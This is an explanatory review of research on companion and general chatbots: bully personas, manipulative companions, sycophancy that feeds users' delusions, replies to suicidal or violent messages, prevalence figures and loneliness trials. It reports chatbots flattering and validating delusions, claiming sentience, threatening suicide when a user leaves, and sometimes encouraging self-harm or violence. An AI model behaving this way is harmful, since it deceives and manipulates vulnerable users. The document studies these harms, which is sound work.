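On role-play platforms, some characters insult users because their creators wrote them that way. The fourth most popular character in Lee and Joseph's data, with 259 million chats, was "Alice the Bully", whose greeting begins, "Get out of my way, you dweeb." The second most popular, Sukuna, opened by calling the user a fool. In 2023, *Toxicity in ChatGPT* reported that assigning a persona could make ChatGPT up to six times as toxic as its default, so a model's default politeness offers limited protection when its character description tells it to play a bully.

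Lee and Joseph analysed 2.1 million English greetings to find out what kinds of stories people create. Drama with a boyfriend or husband was among the most popular themes, and the men ranged from supportive to jealous to abusive. In a sample of the greetings, human readers judged the user less powerful than the other characters in 43% and more powerful in 17%.

Many people presumably enjoy this, as they enjoy similar plots in romance novels. Someone who opens a chat with Alice the Bully has also been told what to expect. But the greeting is a poor warning when the character changes later. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants started a relationship with a Character.AI companion who seemed to be a gentleman. She didn't know the book he came from, in which he has a mental illness. He later called her an idiot and forbade her to wear a dress to a party, and when she tried to break up with him,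 he threatened suicide. She said this scared her even though she knew he wasn't real, and it left her afraid to try such a relationship again.

Lee and Joseph studied how people write characters rather than how they use them, so they can't show how often this happens. They point out that a platform can easily put a warning on a greeting but can't easily control the conversation that follows. In their data, 1.6% of the characters accounted for over 80% of all interactions, so a platform could start by testing those characters in long conversations, including ones in which the user tries to leave. *CompanionSafe* (2026) already tests models in that situation.

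### Design or imitation

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep people using them. They describe "relationship-based deceptive patterns", features that exploit people's urge to build and maintain relationships so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. Companies do have a commercial motive, since these apps make money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. But Chen and Hiniker studied what chatbots wrote to 16 people, not how companies made decisions, and a reader can't tell from a clingy message whether a designer asked for it or the model learned it from fiction.

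Some of the behaviour must come partly from design decisions. A language model can learn to flirt from its training text, but somebody had to build the software that blurs an image and charges users to reveal it, and somebody had to decide that a companion should send notifications. Complaints fell after Replika's 2023 restrictions, which shows that the company could reduce the advances when it chose to.

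Other behaviour makes little sense as a commercial strategy. Replika told some users that it had cheated on them, and it brushed off others who wanted to talk about their feelings. But human writing is full of unfaithful and inattentive partners, and a model that has learned to continue love stories has learned to write them too. The grabbed arm in De Freitas and colleagues' audit is also familiar from romantic fiction.

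Replies from general assistants are further evidence for imitation. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion on ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. Another participant, who used Claude and Gemini, said her relationship became romantic after the chatbot ended an essay by thanking its "human partner". No companion company designed those replies, though months of affectionate conversation probably encouraged them.

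Flourish, the one app built for wellness, never manipulated anyone, which seems to suggest that design explains the manipulation. However, Flourish differs from the others in more than its business model, and the business model doesn't explain the differences among the other five. Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie all carry advertising, but Chai had the lowest rate of manipulation of the five and PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so the character cards may account for some of the manipulation.

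A third possibility combines the two. A model may learn possessive and seductive language from human writing, and training on users' reactions may then strengthen whatever keeps them talking. Williams and colleagues showed in simulations that such training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone asking for it. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, wrote on Reddit that from August 2021 the chatbot ran on an in-house version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on user feedback. Some users also suspected that "toxic users" had trained it to be toxic. The combined explanation seems the most likely for much of the behaviour, but testing it would require the companies' prompts, training rewards and internal experiments. De Freitas and colleagues leave the cause open, and their paper includes no response from the companies whose apps they tested.

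Companies' actions are better documented than their intentions. Replika's developers restricted erotic role-play in early 2023 amid hostile press coverage and an order from Italy's data protection authority, and restored it for selected users about a month later. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chat in November 2025. The ban keeps minors away from characters like Alice but does not change how those characters treat adults.

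## Users in crisis and users with delusions

Some of the worst outcomes that people have linked to chatbots involve a chatbot agreeing with someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking about suicide, without any hostility in its messages. A delusion is a fixed belief that a person keeps despite strong evidence against it. Psychosis is a wider loss of contact with reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. Journalists and psychiatrists have described people who developed delusions, or whose delusions got worse, during long conversations with chatbots.

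### How the loop works

The reported cases tend to start with ordinary use. According to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, users typically move from practical tasks to personal questions, and the chatbot's sycophancy then strengthens their harmful beliefs. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in more detail. People come to trust a chatbot that has been useful, and those who are lonely or stressed may start confiding in it. Because they don't fear being judged, they may mention a strange idea that they would keep from a friend. The model restates the idea approvingly and develops it, sometimes with invented facts. The user then returns with a firmer version of the idea, and the model develops that too.

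Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise the case of a 26-year-old American woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy.

Such an idea stays in the conversation history, and memory can carry it into later conversations, so a suspicion from last week may be part of the context for a question asked today.

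*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, and lists lost sleep and withdrawal from human contact among the harms that may come first. Friends and relatives are most likely to question a delusion, so a user who loses touch with them is left with the chatbot as the main source of opinion about it. But withdrawal can also be an early sign of psychosis, so it is hard to tell whether the chatbot caused it.

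A similar loop can form when a user is distressed but not delusional. If the chatbot's replies only mirror the user's hopelessness, the user may keep going over the same painful thoughts, which tends to worsen the distress.

### How true facts can support a false belief

A source that picks its facts can mislead even someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a man gives a 50% chance to the idea that his neighbours are watching him, and they aren't. Each day brings two small facts that bear on the question, such as a parked car or a moving curtain. Each fact looks suspicious with probability 3/5 if the neighbours are watching and 2/5 if they aren't. By Bayes' rule, a suspicious fact multiplies the odds that they are watching by 1.5, and an innocent one divides them by 1.5. After s suspicious facts and n innocent ones:

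odds = 1.5^(s − n)

If an impartial source reports one of the two facts at random each day, the man hears about 20 suspicious facts and 30 innocent ones in 50 days, and his confidence in the false belief falls to 1.7%. If the source agrees with him, it reports a suspicious fact whenever there is one, which is on 1 − (3/5)² = 64% of days. He hears about 32 suspicious facts and 18 innocent ones, and his confidence rises to 99.7%. Every fact is true and his arithmetic is correct, but he mistakenly assumes that the source chooses its facts at random, and this is his only error.

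The same calculation shows why contact with other people matters. With the agreeing source alone, he takes about 43 days to become 99% sure. If his sister also tells him one randomly chosen fact of her own each day, he takes about 150 days. If two relatives do this, his confidence falls.

The probabilities in this example come from Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their simulated chatbot is less one-sided, because it supports whichever opinion the user voices in that round, true or false. The more confident the user is in the false belief, the more often they voice it. If the chatbot always agrees but reports only true facts, the tipping point works out at about 71% confidence, above which the false belief tends to strengthen and below which it tends to fade.

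Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became 99% sure of a false belief. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened half the time with one that always agreed and could invent facts. The rate was measurably higher even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic.

They also tested two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic helped considerably, and very sycophantic chatbots became less dangerous because warned users noticed the sycophancy. But warned users were still at increased risk when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Warned users were also more vulnerable to a chatbot that chose which true facts to present than to one that made things up, probably because selection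 is harder to notice.

The simulation shows that a rational person could spiral, but it doesn't estimate how often real people do. Chandra and colleagues chose its numerical values arbitrarily, and the simulated user hears from no one but the chatbot. The model also leaves out sleep loss and mood, which feature in many real cases.

### Chat logs from people who spiralled

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of real cases. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from 19 people, many from a support group, who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Among the chats whose model could be identified, most were with GPT-4o. The researchers defined 28 kinds of behaviour and had a language model label every message. Its labels matched the majority view of human readers 77.9% of the time.

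Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. They often rephrased something the user had said, extended it, and told the user that it was unique and had huge implications.

One user had a chatbot write a message meant to preserve its personality, then pasted it into one new conversation after another, doing by hand what a memory feature does automatically. The chatbot later claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior".

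Romance and claims of sentience tended to occur together. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may have kept people talking, or users who were already absorbed may have been more romantic.

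Moore and colleagues checked by hand every message labelled as suicidal or violent. In response to the 69 messages that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbots acknowledged the user's pain 66.2% of the time. They discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time, and encouraged or facilitated it 9.9% of the time. They did worse with the 82 messages about harming others, discouraging violence only 16.7% of the time. The researchers give two figures, 17% and 33%, for how often the chatbots encouraged violence.

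These percentages describe severe cases, not most users' experience. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show which of the behaviours make a spiral more likely.

### Who influences whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agreeable chatbot only echoes a delusion that would have grown anyway. It used chat logs from 19 people, collected by largely the same team. In its statistical model, each delusional message raises the chance of further ones, and this influence then fades. A version in which the user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot has no influence on the user.

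A user's delusional message initially influenced the chatbot about four and a half times as much as a chatbot's delusional message influenced the user. But the user's influence faded faster, halving in about 0.5 turns, compared with 0.8 for the chatbot's. The chatbot's accumulated influence on itself was the strongest, as one would expect of a program that continues the text it is given. On average, its own earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion.

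With about 390,000 messages, even a weak influence would be statistically significant. Mehta and colleagues also warn that timing does not prove cause. A sleepless week or a developing illness could change what the user writes from one message to the next and make the chatbot appear responsible. An experiment that deliberately fed people's delusions would show whether the chatbot was responsible, but it would be unethical.

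Researchers can safely experiment on the chatbot's side of the conversation. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' conversations to newer models and had another model judge the replies. The original replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, 86.2% of the time. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4, 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20.

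The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they replayed the excerpts to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was only 50.3%. The missing system prompts and memory may also explain part of that gap. If so, the test understates the risk in real products.

Longer conversation histories made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. For GPT-5.4, every 100 extra messages raised the rate of delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, after allowing for how often the earlier replies had shown such behaviour. So although a model's persona depends heavily on the latest message, a long history can weaken its resistance to a delusion.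 The researchers did not test memory across conversations.

Reasoning before answering helped little. In its reasoning, one Qwen model often justified a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense" but was alive within the narrative through the user's love.

### How companions respond to distress

Most distressed users have no delusions, but the quality of the reply matters to them too. Chu and colleagues built the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy (AC-VRT) to compare what users disclose with how chatbots respond. It sorts user messages into five states, including distress from outside events, distress from within and expressing a significant belief. Replies fall into seven kinds, including advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation and agreement with a belief.

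The researchers applied it to about 47,000 messages from earlier research, some from the four-week experiment with GPT-4.1 and the rest from chats that Replika and Character.AI users had donated. They then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each chatbot was to give each kind of reply to a user in a given state.

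When a user's distress had an internal source, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to give practical advice, and 30 points more likely than Replika. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no dominant response, probably because its data combined many user-made characters. When a user expressed a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed several times as often as it did for any other user state, although follow-up questions were still its most common reply.

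GPT-4.1 increasingly set boundaries with distressed users or referred them elsewhere, but these replies rarely challenged what the user had said. In this category, 55% of replies set a boundary, 37% referred the user to outside help and 8% challenged the user. The labelling model missed about two thirds of the replies in this category, so the breakdown is approximate. The comparison between platforms is also loose, because the GPT-4.1 users were taking part in an experiment, while the other users chose which chats to donate.

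### How common these conversations are

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 to estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The study, led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for "disempowerment", which includes false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really the user's own, and actions that go against the user's values. Claude models rated the conversations so the researchers could work from summaries instead of reading private chats.

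Of the conversations, 0.076%, or about one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, and 0.048% showed signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. About one in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with a severely vulnerable user.

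In some of the worst cases, Claude answered claims of surveillance or divine identity with words like "CONFIRMED", and users built further claims on each reply. Distortion most often arose when Claude validated what the user already believed, and outright fabrication was rare. This resembles the simulated chatbot that needs no false facts. Distortion was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling, as when Claude declared that a partner was clearly a narcissist, so the category isn't a measure of psychosis.

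Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. A company that trained on these ratings could therefore reinforce the problem. The share of rated conversations with some form of disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

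OpenAI has published estimates for both users and messages. The first two columns of figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The head counts come from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, which assumes 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users per week |
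|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The message figure for suicide includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan, which the user figure excludes. Some users appear in more than one row, so the user counts can't be added together.

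Small errors matter a lot at these rates. Suppose 0.04% of users actually showed signs of psychosis or mania, and OpenAI's system found all of them but also wrongly flagged three in every 10,000 other users. It would report 0.07%, and about three in seven of the people it flagged would have been flagged wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives, and warns that its estimates may change materially and that later ones may not be comparable. The system could also miss people who never reveal their symptoms to ChatGPT.

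Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common before chatbots, and any service with 800 million users will have many who experience them. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, OpenAI would need to know whether the symptoms began before or after heavy use, and how often they occur in similar people who don't use ChatGPT. A company that releases a new model to some users before others could compare the two groups, which would at least show whether one model does more harm than another.

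### Cause, trigger or accompaniment

"AI psychosis" is a popular label, not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that hallucinations and disordered thought appear far less often than delusions in accounts of such cases. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because it names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

Cases differ in whether the delusions or the heavy chatbot use came first. The woman who believed she could reach her brother had no history of psychosis, so her case is some of the better evidence that a chatbot can help start a delusion. But she had also been sleeping badly and taking prescribed stimulants. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages when doctors diagnosed his psychosis. He started spending most evenings alone with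 a chatbot only later, while his symptoms improved little on medication. His case could at most show that a chatbot prolonged an illness. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors judged the chatbot to be one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

The main evidence from medical records comes from Denmark, where researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT". Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that the search found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two readers assessed the notes and identified 38 patients whom chatbot use seemed to have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. Other harms involved suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Some other patients used chatbots in ways that may have helped, for example to understand their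 symptoms or feel less lonely.

According to Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, believes there are many more cases than the 38 patients identified, because staff record chatbot use only when they learn of it. That is reasonable, but it also means the records can't provide a rate. Entries describing harm increased over time, partly because staff had become more aware of chatbots. Østergaard proposed in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions, and he thinks the study supports this hypothesis, although the researchers say it doesn't establish cause.

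Nobody can yet say with confidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The argument that they do relies on cases of patients with no psychiatric history and on the plausibility of the feedback loop. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* urges caution about press accounts, including those of suicides, because they depend on what journalists and relatives believed. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, none of which followed real users over time. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users.

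A more cautious view is that chatbots trigger or worsen illness in people who are already vulnerable. This fits psychiatry's diathesis-stress model, in which predisposition and stress combine to produce an episode. A chatbot that is available all night could add to the stress by keeping someone from sleeping and seeing other people, even if it never endorsed a delusion.

Sceptics argue that the illness comes first and the chatbot only supplies its content. People have built delusions around the technology of their time for over a century, and a 1919 psychiatric paper described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them. Mehta and colleagues add that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work, so a chatbot's agreement doesn't prove that a different reply would have been better for the patient. But the comparison with older technology is limited, because a chatbot can respond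 to a person's particular suspicion with new arguments for it, which radio and television could not do.

The evidence that chatbots worsen delusions is stronger than the evidence that they cause them. In several cases, doctors or researchers could read chatbot replies that endorsed the patient's delusion. Taken as a whole, the chat logs also fit the idea that user and chatbot influence each other better than the idea that the chatbot simply echoes the user. However, *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use language models, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots either cause or worsen psychosis. Large studies that follow people from before they start using chatbots could resolve much of the disagreement.

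### Who appears most at risk

Østergaard gives the clearest warning, advising caution for anyone with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder because chatbots tend to validate beliefs. The Danish records support this, but they cover only psychiatric patients, so they can't show how much greater the risk is for these patients than for other people.

Isolation, lost sleep, and the use of stimulants or other drugs recur in the case reports, though these are also known to strain mental health without a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues also list treating the chatbot as a conscious being and overestimating its authority as risk factors. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on theory and individual cases.

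In Sharma and colleagues' larger dataset, disempowerment potential became more common as users showed more vulnerability, dependence or attachment, or deferred more to Claude as an authority. Attachment and deference were most strongly linked to signs of actual harm. However, the same model rated both the users' state and the harm from the same conversation, which may have exaggerated the links. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe dependence involved someone whose other sources of support had collapsed. Most of the rest involved people who still had some support, so isolation can't fully explain the dependence.

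Vulnerable users may also get worse replies. Chu and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was 27 percentage points less likely to ask a follow-up question when a user with high scores for depression, anxiety and loneliness described distress from outside events. On Replika, similar users got more follow-up questions about distress from within, but less agreement with their beliefs. The researchers call these comparisons exploratory because some groups were small.

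There is strong concern about adolescents but little evidence. The scoping review suggests that lost sleep and social withdrawal may be more dangerous for them because their brains are still developing, but its sources on this point are conceptual. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl in London who arrived at hospital with delusions and hallucinations after a week of total insomnia. Over the previous three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which told her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and a fast heartbeat, so doctors had to investigate physical causes as well.

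Aquilina cites a survey in which 25% of almost 11,000 people aged 13 to 17 had used chatbots for mental health support. This shows how many young people might be exposed, but not how many are harmed. The chat-log studies can't show how many are harmed either, because only four of the 19 participants in the study by Moore and colleagues gave any demographic information, and those four were between 30 and 55.

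## Whether companion chatbots help or harm: trials and the debate

Most people who talk to a chatbot for company have no delusions and are not in crisis. Chat logs can't show whether the habit is good for them, because nobody knows how they would have fared without it. Randomised trials are better evidence because researchers assign the chatbots at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance.

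### A trial that varied the chatbot's warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what happens when a chatbot acts like a friend. They made a steering vector for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, such as humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of personal interest in the user. They added it to Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, producing versions that ranged from cold and formal (−1) to extremely friendly (+1). They steered the model rather than prompting it because participants could have overridden a prompt by asking the model to behave differently.

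The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomized whether each person would discuss personal and emotional matters or British policy debates, and whether the model could draw on earlier chats. In a comparison trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

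The table shows the average difference between people who had a friendly version of the chatbot and people who had a cold one. The first six outcomes are on a scale from 0 to 100, and the last two are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ from one another.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| Feeling understood by the model | +10.3 |
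| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

The emotional health measure combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure combined loneliness and contact with other people. Both estimated effects were small and precise. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 SD, so using a friendly chatbot instead of a cold one for a month probably made very little difference to the average person. Mood did improve after each conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month.

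The topic mattered slightly more than the warmth. People who discussed emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. But they did no worse than people who had only one conversation, while the political group did somewhat better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations may have kept people from a benefit they could have had elsewhere, rather than harming them directly. The comparison with the single-conversation group is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomise people between the two trials.

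Attachment grew as enjoyment fell. In the first session, people found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Yet they became sadder about conversations ending, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access, and 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. The wish for future AI companionship seems to require repeated contact, since a single conversation with a friendly version had no significant effect on it a month later.

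Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less. They found it in 23% of participants. But they sorted everyone into four groups by how their liking and wanting changed, so ordinary fluctuations would have made some people fit the pattern anyway. Comparing chatbot versions is more informative. One additional person showed the pattern for every 23 who had a friendly version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the friendly version also discussed emotional topics. These changes in ratings over a month don't amount to a diagnosis of dependence.

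The strongest effects came at a steering strength of about +0.5, and the extremely friendly version put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for the same behaviour, and the scores rose by nearly one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a strength of 0.28, so commercial chatbots seem to have been approaching the level that creates the most attachment. Developers who train on people's first impressions would overestimate how much users enjoy a friendly manner after several weeks.

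### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They assigned each person a chat format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

Two versions of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* report different results. In the March 2025 version, people who used voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed, and those given personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who chose their own. The abstract that the MIT Media Lab gives for the paper reports no significant effects of voice or topic. These differences are too fragile to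 guide product design, because they disappeared when researchers reanalysed the same trial.

In both versions, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. This finding is correlational, because participants decided how long to talk, and somebody having a lonely month may well talk for longer. Participants averaged a little over five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial is a poor guide to how companion chatbots affect someone who spends whole evenings with one.

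The trial also could not show whether using ChatGPT was better than not using it, since every participant used it. Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across all the groups over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further result, apparently from the same trial, since it has the same number of people and the same three kinds of topic. Daily conversations shifted people's preferences for personal talk from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. This agrees with the British trial, in which a month of emotional conversations raised the intention to seek AI companionship by 7.5 points.

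### Compared with a person, a diary or a word game

The best evidence that companion chatbots relieve loneliness comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers measured people's loneliness before and after one of several activities. Talking to a companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, more than watching YouTube videos, and more than people had expected. In a further experiment, the relief recurred over a week of daily use. The researchers also compared a caring companion with an assistant that showed no empathy, and concluded that people benefited mainly because they felt heard.

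A two-week trial at the University of British Columbia found that chatting with a supportive bot did not make students less lonely. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and other researchers assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks: texting another first-year student they didn't know, chatting with a bot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam did no better than the journal on loneliness, but it eased negative moods more.

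The two results are compatible if a chat relieves loneliness temporarily without changing how lonely someone is in general. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness around each conversation, whereas the Canadian researchers measured it at the start and on day 15. But the Canadian comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that students in the human-partner group had briefly met face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier chats.

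Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners, yet students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li thinks that people also feel they matter when they can look after somebody else, and that a companion may not give them that chance. Many companion apps do invite users to look after the character, but the trial didn't test that.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect of Replika on loneliness, social health or relationships, but with about 90 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. That score counted helpful and harmful effects alike, so it doesn't show whether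 the effects were good.

The results of a larger experiment from 2026 were less reassuring, as participants ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. Fortune (2026) calls the working paper, by Louis Fréget and two other researchers, one of the largest causal tests yet of whether chatbots can relieve loneliness. Fréget suspects, but has not shown, that some conversations prolong a grievance or a worry and leave a person slightly less inclined to go out.

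Much of the disagreement comes from what chatbots are compared with. They do better than videos or nothing, but worse than a new acquaintance. Someone deciding whether to open a companion app at midnight probably has only videos or nothing as alternatives, whereas a university trying to help lonely students could introduce them to new people instead.

### Therapy chatbots and users' own accounts

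Chatbots built for treatment have better results than general companions. A 2025 trial at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot developed with clinicians, in 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 of them access to Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, symptoms fell by an average of 51% in the Therabot group, a larger improvement than in the waiting-list group.

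People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, so some of the difference between the groups could come from hope or attention. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in, which companion apps rarely offer. The result therefore supports a supervised treatment for people with specific conditions, but it is only weak evidence about companion chatbots. Kirk and colleagues likewise note that their finding of no benefit applies to general-purpose AI, not to systems trained for therapy.

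There is some evidence for products in between. The 2026 review describes a six-week study in which college students given a wellness companion app improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students without it. Again, the comparison group had no substitute activity.

Users often report that companions help. De Freitas and colleagues found mentions of loneliness and relief in app reviews, and cite a survey of student Replika users who were lonelier than the average student but felt well supported by the app. Some users credit a companion with reducing their suicidal thoughts. These accounts deserve weight because users know best whether a conversation comforted them. They are less reliable about longer-term effects, because users can't know how the same year would have gone without the app, and people who found it useless are less likely to still be using it when researchers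 ask.

Young people's ratings are more lukewarm. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey in which almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of Poles did. In most countries, the most common rating was medium.

### What surveys can and can't show

For that survey, published in November 2026, Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab questioned more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't. The researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness leads young people to AI, whether AI affects their social lives, or whether something else explains both.

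An invented example shows why. Suppose 300 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely ones and a quarter of the others try a companion that has no effect on anyone. That makes 325 users, about a third of the total, as in Gallup's survey. Of the users, 150 (46%) are lonely, compared with 150 of the 675 non-users (22%), so users are about twice as likely to be lonely. Even if the companion had cured a third of the lonely users, 31% of users would still be lonely, more than the 22% of non-users, so a survey could make a helpful product look harmful.

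Following the same people over time lets researchers see which change came first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any change in connection.

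In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn says that turning to AI for companionship can "potentially exacerbate feelings of loneliness". The word "potentially" is important because something that changed between two surveys, such as a break-up, could increase both chatbot use and loneliness, and researchers could not detect this from the order of the answers.

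*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed Character.AI users for about a year. People who used it more intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and confided in it more. Those who remained heavily engaged had lower wellbeing at the end, and spending less time with other people accounted for much of the link. But the researchers measured final chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so the same pattern would appear if unhappy people had stopped going out and then turned to Character.AI. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey, and the links were small.

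In Zhang and colleagues' earlier survey of Character.AI users, people who used chatbots for companionship had lower wellbeing, especially if they confided a lot, but more intensive use overall went with higher wellbeing. People with few close contacts were also more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. The title of Stanford HAI's news item about this research, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), suggests a causal effect that a survey taken at one time can't establish.

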